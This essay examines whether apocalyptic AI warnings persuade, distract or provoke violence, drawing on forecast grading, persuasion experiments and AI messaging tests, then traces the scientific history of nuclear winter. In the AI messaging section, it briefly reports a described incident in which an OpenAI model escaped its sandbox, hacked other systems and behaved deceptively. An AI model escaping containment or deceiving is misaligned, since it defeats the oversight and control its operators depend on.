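In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored part of their own scenario and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85 per cent on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5 per cent. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

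In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of this rise may come from a change in what they counted, because they had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025. They also admitted that the scenario had clearly missed in predicting that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as they had seen no sign of that.

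The next forecasts will be harder to score. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers just to prove that AI can replace them, so judges will have to infer whether a superhuman AI researcher exists. The forecasts also assume that nobody slows development, so if governments or companies do, the forecasts will be neither right nor wrong. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 90 per cent chance that coding would be fully automated by April 2030, so he will have to explain the miss if it is not. Lifland's forecast did not reach 90 per cent until October 2070.

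None of these results would show whether AI will kill anyone. *AI 2027* could be right about the speed of progress and wrong about the extermination at the end, since powerful AI might prove easy to control. Forecasts of extinction can only be recorded as failures, because no one would be left to record a success.

Each year that passes without a predicted catastrophe is still some evidence against the prediction. Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich, asked how many years the world has to go on before people who predicted its end admit that their reason was wrong. Shlegeris's figure, which gives the events a 20 per cent chance of happening within the year, allows a rough answer. If a sceptic gives the same events a 1 per cent chance and none of them happens, the result favours the sceptic by 0.99 to 0.80, or about 1.24 to one. If both repeated their forecasts annually, five years without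 any of the events would favour the sceptic by about 3 to one, and ten by more than 8 to one.

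## Do the labels, or the apocalyptic style itself, change what people believe and do?

Most people hear a warning once, sometimes with a remark that the speaker belongs to a doomsday cult, and decide how much of it to believe without tracking forecasts for ten years. Experimenters have studied that decision both by attacking the person who makes a claim and by making the claim itself more frightening. The results of one kind of experiment can't be assumed to hold for the other, since an audience could ignore the word "doomer" and still be put off by talk of extinction.

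### Attacks on the messenger

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked 439 American college students to rate scientific claims that were unfamiliar or invented. One claim, attributed to a Dr Martinez, was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each student saw twelve claims, six alone and six with a sentence of criticism. For the foot powder, the criticism might be that the study had no control group, that Martinez had fabricated data, that the manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, or that his colleagues thought him sloppy.

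The researchers asked students to rate each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), judging whether it was true, not what they thought of the scientist. They then measured how far each criticism moved ratings from the claim's average rating without criticism. They repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an online panel. The *d* in the table is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, a measure of how much they varied.

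| Criticism | Students' shift against the claim | Adults' shift against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The study was flawed | 0.63 points (*d* = 0.44) | 0.57 points (*d* = 0.39) |
| He fabricated data in this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| He fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| He had a financial interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| His university had low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
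| His colleagues thought him sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

Criticism over a consulting fee did about as much damage as criticism over a flaw in the study, or even fraud. The two attacks on competence had no statistically significant effect. Barnes and colleagues suggest that trust depends on ability, benevolence and integrity, and that doubts about ability matter less than doubts about the other two. The participants did not weigh the criticisms as a careful reviewer would. Such a reviewer would check a study more closely because of a fee but reject it if the data were fabricated, and would worry more about a reputation for sloppiness than the participants did.

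If the same pattern holds for AI, David Sacks's charge about rich donors and the charge that executives are advertising their products will do more damage than jokes about anyone's intelligence. "Cult" is harder to classify because it attacks a person's judgement, which is a kind of ability, but also hints at manipulation, which is a matter of integrity. Barnes and colleagues did not test "cult", "doomer" or "alarmist", so their figures can't show how much those words harm someone who warns about AI. Their participants also had no reason to care about the foot powder, read no reply from Martinez, and gave their ratings immediately. People who have been hearing about dangerous machines for years may be harder to persuade.

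Some people may call a speaker a cultist because they already reject the warning, in which case the label results from their disbelief rather than causing it. *When research is me-search* explains that laypeople more readily dismiss scientific evidence that contradicts their beliefs or threatens their values, and that they may discredit the source to protect a group they belong to. An experimenter could test whether the label itself has an effect by showing everyone the same AI warning and adding the label for a randomly chosen half.

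Listeners also become suspicious without hearing from critics. In an experiment described in *Controversy matters*, people thought a scientist was trying to persuade them even when the scientist only reported findings about climate change, and they thought so more strongly when the scientist also argued for a solution. Someone who warns about AI and demands a law may therefore lose some trust even if no critic has mentioned a cult.

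### Frightening messages and false alarms

Much of the argument that dire warnings backfire goes back to an experiment on climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that news of a coming catastrophe threatens people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by denying the catastrophe.

In their first experiment, 97 students said how far they agreed with statements such as "people get what they deserve". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, all the students then read an article that began with the same facts from the UN's climate panel. Half read an ending about apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one about possible solutions, such as new technology to reduce carbon emissions. Students who believed strongly in a just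 world became more sceptical about global warming after the apocalyptic ending, and less sceptical after the hopeful one. But the endings differed in more than tone, because only students who read the hopeful one were told that something could be done.

According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, the second experiment had 45 online volunteers. About half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", which primed them to think of the world as just, and the rest unscrambled sentences about justice failing. After dire messages, the first group was more sceptical about climate change than the second. With 22 or 23 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is at least about 0.85, well above anything Barnes and colleagues found. Experiments this small also tend to exaggerate the size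 of the effects they do find.

A much larger experiment, published in 2024 by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team, had mixed results. It compared eleven ways to influence people's views on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Arousing negative emotions with frightening information increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12 per cent, more than any other method. Other methods did more to increase belief and policy support. None of the eleven, including the frightening information, got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

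Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, tested urgency outside the laboratory with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, which was advertising local talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reported that advertisements telling people what to do drew more engagement than polite invitations, and that pictures of climate impacts such as floods worked better than pictures of protests. Earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite version, so people can be wrong about which messages will move them. But an urgent instruction is not the same as a prediction of doom, and people who click on an advertisement may already agree with it.

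False alarms may do damage that a calm tone would not prevent. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties where a larger share of past tornado warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths, probably because fewer people took shelter. Forecasters issue tornado warnings often, and residents soon learn whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI rarely predict an event so near or so easy to recognise, which makes it harder for the public to lose trust in the same way, or to regain it.

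### Which AI warnings move people?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

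Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations. It also ranked messages against one another, so existential risk could come last even if all 18 messages made people more concerned. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but among 18- to 24-year-olds it came fourth of six. Helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction is one way AI could cause a catastrophe, and messages about such weapons did moderately well overall. Respondents may therefore have been rejecting the story about machines taking over more than the idea of mass death.

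A British experiment came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes a preregistered trial by the research group Social Change Lab in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On a relative index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

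Messages about jobs did much better in the American test than in the British one, which used different questions, but messages about extinction did badly in both. The LessWrong post finds the same pattern outside experiments. PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania got more than 1,800 signatures. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a march.

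A message that doesn't mobilise people may still convince them. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation in which Greg Kestin raised objections, and questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

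Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 gave a higher probability afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. The median rose more because the survey offered seven broad ranges, so a few people switching ranges could move it by 20 points. People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

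The estimates did not fall after a talk with that title, which suggests that apocalyptic wording does not always drive people away. But the audience's estimates were unusual even before the talk. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. About 180 people attended, and those who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results.

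A real incident may be more persuasive than a bold title or a famous name. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

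In August the script instead described the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that it made catastrophic risks seem plausible, which the executives' warnings had not done.

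Engagious did not report how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, the August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* but still took the danger seriously. Participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Campaigners for those policies may therefore not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

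### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru and other critics charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this more directly in three online experiments run in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the answers.

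The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

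The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These results don't support the idea that frightening news about AI makes readers deny the danger.

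If the distraction charge is right, the same headlines should also have made people less concerned about immediate risks. The table shows how much the headlines changed people's ratings of that concern. The adjusted *P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *P* |
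|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most of the changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction charge implies, though only the first is statistically significant. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, where readers of existential headlines thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred. That drop narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them about every immediate risk instead of one. People in all the groups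 of the third experiment still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems. This careful wording fits the evidence, because participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for three years. They could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas governments with limited time and money cannot always prioritize both. Critics such as Kayser-Bril and Lennard worry mostly about how executives and politicians use talk of extinction, and Hoes and Gilardi studied neither group. Their findings do weaken one version of the charge, in which ordinary readers become so frightened of future machines that they stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs.

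### Despair

There is much less evidence for Yann LeCun's complaint about despair. According to The Decoder, he agreed that fear can concentrate people's minds on finding solutions, but thought warnings about AI were having the opposite effect. The PauseAI messages he was responding to show that some people who believe the warnings suffer badly, but not whether the warnings started their suffering, because anxious people may be more likely to join such a group.

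LeCun fears that people believe warnings of extinction and give up, while Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people push the thought away. These views are hard to reconcile, but both could be right about different people. A small number might take the warnings very seriously while most soon forget them, and a survey average would hide the first group.

Better evidence would come from asking the same people about their sleep, mood and plans before and after they heard the warnings. Kestin and Soares could have asked these questions at Harvard, where many attendees left with a higher p(doom), but their survey covered only beliefs, confidence, priorities and background.

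### Violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled there to kill the chief executive of an AI company, threw the firebomb and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. According to the complaint, police found him with a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. It told the chief executive that if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine". The department noted that these were allegations and that Moreno-Gama was presumed innocent.

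Newsday (2026) reported that court filings quoted a warning of "impending extinction" from the writings of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman. He faced up to life in prison on state charges that included attempted murder. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that his lawyers said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis", and that one of them called the case "a property crime at best", since nobody was hurt. A mental health crisis and a fear of AI are compatible explanations, since the crisis might explain why he became violent and the fear might explain why he chose Altman.

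The other case critics cite is the Zizians, a small group from the fringes of the rationalist community. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) links the group to six deaths and writes that its leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

The deaths fit that description badly. Those who died were a landlord in California, the parents of one of the group's associates, a US Border Patrol agent and two people connected with the group. None was an AI developer. The group had also turned against other rationalists long before most of the deaths. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others protesting at a retreat run by a rationalist organisation. The Zizians are better evidence that a small, isolated group can become dangerous than that people kill because they expect AI to end the world.

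Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues more broadly that people who believe the end is near will tolerate more risk and support more extreme action, because ordinary moral rules seem to matter less. Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality and give followers a sense of urgency. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, justified nearly 20 years of bombings as a way to save humanity from technology. Abrams also reports that Moreno-Gama had told podcast journalists before the attack that AI would probably end the human race.

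This is a plausible account of how some attackers think. But Abrams selected people who were violent. To find out whether apocalyptic belief makes violence more likely, she would also need to count the believers who are not violent. Her article cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone, so believing the end is near must be a very poor predictor of violence by itself. People also attack executives without expecting an apocalypse, as the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in 2024 showed.

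A very small effect could still lead to deaths, and the persuasion experiments would not detect it. If a warning turned one listener in a million into an attacker, Hoes and Gilardi's 10,800 participants would almost certainly have included none, but an audience of 100 million would include about a hundred. Warnings could also lead people who were already violent to attack someone like Altman instead of another target, which would put him in more danger even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

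After the attack, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied that AI executives had spread the frightening message themselves. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". If such words can contribute to an attack, they can do so whether the speaker is a campaigner or the head of OpenAI.

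Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism" and rely on "facts and not fear". That is sensible advice for people who exaggerate, but it is less helpful to a researcher who honestly puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, because that number is frightening even when stated soberly. The researcher can still explain how uncertain the number is, point to lawful ways of reducing the danger, and say plainly that killing an executive is wrong and would not stop other companies from building the same systems.

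Even if Moreno-Gama acted because he feared extinction, his attack is not evidence about how likely AI is to cause it. The attack can still be a reason to choose words carefully.

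## How did nuclear winter lose scientific standing, and what has it regained?

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues warned that, by their calculations, smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere, and Sagan set out to tell as many people as possible. Within three years other scientists had found a milder result, and critics were accusing Sagan of misusing science for politics. By 1994 research on nuclear winter had almost stopped. It resumed in 2007, and most models since then have again shown serious cooling, but scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause it.

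### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter would come from fires, not from the explosions themselves. The heat of a nuclear fireball can ignite buildings kilometres away, and the blast breaks gas lines and starts more fires. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, in which a central column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. Nuclear tests did not cool the climate this way because they took place one at a time over many years, in deserts, atolls and tundra, where there were no cities to burn.

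City fires produce soot rich in black carbon, which absorbs sunlight. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot there can last for years. A firestorm alone might carry smoke that high. Smoke that stops a little lower can climb further, because sunlight heats the dark particles and they warm the surrounding air, which rises.

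The soot then spreads around the world. It warms the stratosphere and keeps sunlight from the ground, so the land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Rainfall declines, frost shortens the growing season and crops fail, even in countries far from the war. Each step is uncertain, and according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next.

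### The TTAPS paper

The atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from a nuclear war in 1982, though they did not estimate its effect on temperature. Sagan came to the question through his work on Mars. When the spacecraft Mariner 9 arrived there in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, warming the upper air and cooling the ground. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon used the same physics to calculate how much volcanic eruptions cool the Earth. Their answers, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. They then joined Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman to study nuclear war. The five published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* on 23 December 1983, and the paper soon became known as TTAPS, from their initials.

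Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, or 5 billion tons of TNT, with about 10,400 explosions and a fifth of the explosive power falling on cities and industry. In this scenario, sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a Johns Hopkins University review, put the land temperature at about −20 °C a month after the war, with below-average temperatures for 300 days. The original paper's abstract gave a range of −15 to −25 °C for many wars of this size.

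A much smaller war, with 100 megatons all exploded over cities, also produced months of freezing weather. Its smoke had an average optical depth above 2 for weeks. A layer with optical depth τ lets through a fraction e^(−τ) of the direct light from overhead, so at τ = 2 about 14 per cent gets through.

These results depended heavily on how much smoke the cities produced. Sagan, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, listed the assumptions. In the main scenario, 12,000 square kilometres of inner city burned, with 10 grams of fuel on every square centimetre, and 1.1 per cent of that fuel became smoke. The fires also covered 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, with 1.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre, of which 3.6 per cent became smoke. Multiplying these figures gives:

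Inner cities: 12,000 km² × 10 g/cm² × 1.1% ≈ 13 million tonnes

Suburbs: 230,000 km² × 1.5 g/cm² × 3.6% ≈ 124 million tonnes

Urban smoke totals about 137 million tonnes. Sagan thought severe effects would begin at about 100 million tonnes. If the suburbs had produced half as much smoke, the urban total would have been below that level, although dust and forest fires would have added to it. For the 100-megaton war, he assumed that 3.3 per cent of the fuel in inner cities became smoke, three times the proportion in the main scenario.

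The model was also one-dimensional. It simulated heat and particles moving up and down a single column of air, with no winds to carry smoke sideways or bring warmth from the sea. The five scientists acknowledged that their results were "necessarily imprecise".

### *Parade* before *Science*

Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983) described the results to readers of *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, almost eight weeks before the paper came out. A public conference in Washington opened the next day. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quoted one of its promoters, who thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped it get coverage, because reporters who were kept from covering the invasion properly came home and needed something else to write about.

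Nearly 100 scientists had examined the findings at a closed meeting in April, but those who had not attended could not check the work before millions of people had read about it.

Sagan also went further in *Parade* than the paper did in *Science*. The paper's abstract said that long exposure to cold, dark and radioactivity "could pose a serious threat to human survivors". In *Parade* he wrote of "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". That claim came from a companion study by 20 biologists and other scientists, who concluded that nobody could exclude extinction. Its first author was Paul Ehrlich, whose famine forecasts for the 1970s had already failed. His record was a reason to check the biology carefully, but a different group had produced the temperature estimates.

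Sagan began his *Foreign Affairs* essay that winter by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters". He noted that some policymakers had dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist. To meet that standard, he cited the April meeting, half a dozen confirming calculations and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had also found that a full-scale war would dramatically affect the atmosphere.

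This was good evidence that the danger deserved serious study. It was weaker evidence for the temperatures and durations Sagan gave, because nobody had yet run a detailed three-dimensional model of the whole process, and the groups shared many guesses about smoke.

Later in the essay, however, Sagan thought it wise, with so much at stake, to consider the worst case unless its probability was extremely small. He pointed out that extinction would also prevent the births of some 500 trillion people over the next ten million years. This principle is compatible with the earlier one because it is about how to act rather than what to believe, but readers could easily miss the difference when Sagan was both announcing the forecast and recommending the precautions.

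### The warhead threshold

Sagan mainly recommended cutting the world's nuclear arsenals by more than 90 per cent. He estimated that a war would trigger a climatic catastrophe if it involved more than about 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind designed to strike an enemy's homeland. He argued that if the world had fewer warheads than the threshold, no accident or mad leader could cause nuclear winter.

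The estimate was rough, as he acknowledged, and the number of warheads was a poor guide to the amount of smoke. A few hundred explosions over cities might produce enough smoke for a nuclear winter, but it could take 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at missile silos to raise enough dust. A country that had to give up most of its weapons might also aim the rest at cities, where they would do the most damage. Scouras and colleagues think the climatic danger could therefore fall much less than the number of warheads.

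Many officials believed that large arsenals prevented war by making retaliation certain, so they thought Sagan was asking for something dangerous on the basis of an unfinished calculation. His threshold also made the number of weapons America should own depend on the details of a climate model, which gave people who disliked the policy a reason to look for faults in the science.

Sagan anticipated some of the strategic objections. He wrote that a country might try to win with an attack just below the threshold for nuclear winter, or move its missiles into cities so that any attack on them would trigger one. He thought these dangers strengthened the case for cutting nuclear arsenals, but a reader could just as well conclude that a climatic threshold would give military planners something new to exploit.

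### "Nuclear autumn"

Scientists soon built better models. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986), published in *Foreign Affairs*, which had also published Sagan's essay, presented results from a three-dimensional model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In this model, oceans supplied heat to the land, and winds and rain thinned the smoke and removed some of it.

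For a war in July, three-dimensional models produced an average cooling of roughly 10 to 15 °C over land in the northern middle latitudes, the worst of it lasting weeks. Sagan had written of a drop of 40 °C and expected such models to reduce that figure by about 30 per cent, but the reduction was closer to two-thirds. A war in winter would have a smaller effect because there is less sunlight to block.

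This milder outcome became known as "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider wrote that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". They saw no real prospect of human extinction and no plausible threshold for severe effects.

They had not shown that a nuclear war would be safe for people who survived the bombs. Sagan had estimated in his essay that a fall of 12 to 15 °C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn. Their figure for July is close to that, so even a "nuclear autumn" could destroy a year's harvest. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, notes that the simulations differed only in degree, though many people thought the criticism had debunked the idea.

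The amount of smoke remained the largest problem. In 1986 Joyce Penner of Lawrence Livermore showed in *Nature* that it could determine whether the effects were minor or massive, and that published estimates of it varied widely. A better climate model could not solve this, because modelers still had to enter the amount of smoke as an input.

By the early 1990s, models that represented the oceans better and ran longer simulations gave average land cooling of 10 to 20 °C, which was far less severe than the 1983 forecast but still dangerous. The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* described the theory as making a comeback in a form "far from being a Halloween horror story".

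### Russell Seitz and the missile shield

Political critics started with some of the same weaknesses but went on to attack the scientists' motives. The best known was Russell Seitz, a physicist associated with Harvard. In articles for general readers in 1986, he ridiculed the one-dimensional model for treating the Earth as a dry, featureless ball. He also complained that *Science* had printed a reference marked "In preparation" in place of 136 pages of data, and that Sagan was already drawing policy conclusions in *Foreign Affairs* a week later.

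The complaint about the missing data was fair, since other scientists need such details to reproduce a result. But by 1986 several groups had built their own models, so the case for serious cooling no longer depended on the missing data. Seitz was also right that the original model left out the oceans, but Thompson and Schneider had added them and still found dangerous effects.

*The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on Seitz's blog, quotes scientists who were just as scathing. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. Rathjens knew the work, since Sagan had thanked him for comments on an earlier version of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. In 1986 the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific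 integrity". Both remarks are boundary work. They concern how scientists behaved and what they told the public, and either can be at fault even when the physics is sound.

The post also contrasts a single-digit fall in temperature in recent models with the 1983 figure of −25 °C. This comparison is misleading because the recent figures are averages that include the oceans, while −25 °C was a temperature on land.

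The dispute became entangled with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the planned missile shield that President Reagan had announced in March 1983. Sagan argued that a shield could not prevent nuclear winter. Even optimists expected 5 to 30 per cent of missiles to get through, and 5 per cent of 18,000 warheads is 900, which falls within his threshold range. Reagan instead used nuclear winter to justify the shield. Both men overstated what the climate models could contribute, because the value of a shield depended mainly on whether it would work and how the Soviet Union would respond.

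Seitz was a cousin of Frederick Seitz, a founder of the George C. Marshall Institute, which defended SDI. That connection may help explain his interest in the subject, but it does not make his complaint about the missing data less fair.

### The Kuwait forecast

The end of the Gulf War tested one part of the theory. In January 1991, Sagan and other members of the TTAPS group warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high into the atmosphere and damage harvests across South Asia. On television, Sagan compared the possible effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to crop failures in Europe and North America the following year. The physicist Fred Singer replied that the smoke would stay low and rain would soon remove it.

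Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Persian Gulf went dark and the temperature beneath the smoke fell by several degrees. But little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests survived. Sagan later acknowledged the mistake in his book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

The forecast assumed that sunlight would lift the smoke, so its failure is evidence that scientists had overestimated how easily this happens. It is weaker evidence about a nuclear war, because hundreds of separate wells do not make a firestorm. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months as the sun heated it, which shows that sunlight can lift smoke from some large fires, though not from all of them.

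### Why interest faded

Historians emphasise different causes. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), Lawrence Badash described a combination of uncertain science, publicity and Reagan-era politics. He found that some people accepted the theory but saw nuclear winter as just one more of nuclear war's many horrors. Paul Rubinson showed that the Soviet government cited the theory against the American idea of a limited nuclear war, while Reagan cited it in favour of his missile shield. Because both sides could fit the theory into their existing policies, it gave neither a strong reason to change them.

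Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), put more blame on a few conservative physicists around the Marshall Institute, some of whom later disputed the science of acid rain and global warming. Their account helps explain why the attack was so fierce, but it doesn't explain the scientific revision, since Stephen Schneider was one of the most prominent scientists warning about global warming and had no wish to help the Institute.

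Scouras and colleagues think governments lost interest mainly because the Cold War ended. They add that the proposed remedies were impractical and that scientists had mixed research with politics. But publications in their survey had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall came down and four before the Kuwait fires, so something else must have caused the first decline. It may have been Thompson and Schneider's paper, or scientists may have finished the easy calculations and had no new data on burning cities.

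### Smaller wars and larger models

Research revived when scientists asked what a war between India and Pakistan would do. In 2007 Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and their colleagues modelled 100 Hiroshima-sized explosions, which they expected to put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. For several years, the world in their model was an average of 1.25 °C cooler and had 10 per cent less rain and snow. The same group found that 150 million tonnes, the amount they expected from a war between the United States and Russia, would cool the world by 7 to 8 °C. When they repeated the larger case with a second climate model in 2019, summer temperatures again fell below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere.

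These results suggest that a hundred small warheads, well below the range Sagan gave for his threshold, might be enough to damage harvests. They also suggest that the cooling would increase gradually with the soot, without a sharp threshold.

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would starve in a nuclear winter. They put the simulated cooling into models of crops and fisheries, and assumed that countries stopped trading food and made few changes to what they grew.

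| Soot in the stratosphere | Explosions | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each case hunger threatens many more people than the bombs kill. But the estimates rest on assumed amounts of soot. They would be too high if countries kept trading, planted hardier crops or fed people the grain that now goes to animals, and too low if governments collapsed and nobody could distribute the remaining food.

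Other scientists have begun to check parts of this work. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes new simulations by Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and her team, who found strong cooling in the first several years. They also found that a war between India and Pakistan would damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts for the medical journal *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and malicious use of AI at the top of 17 threats to health this century. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that the commission included famine among the consequences of nuclear war. The ranking is a sign of scientific standing outside climate research, but it adds no new evidence about soot.

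### The dispute over soot

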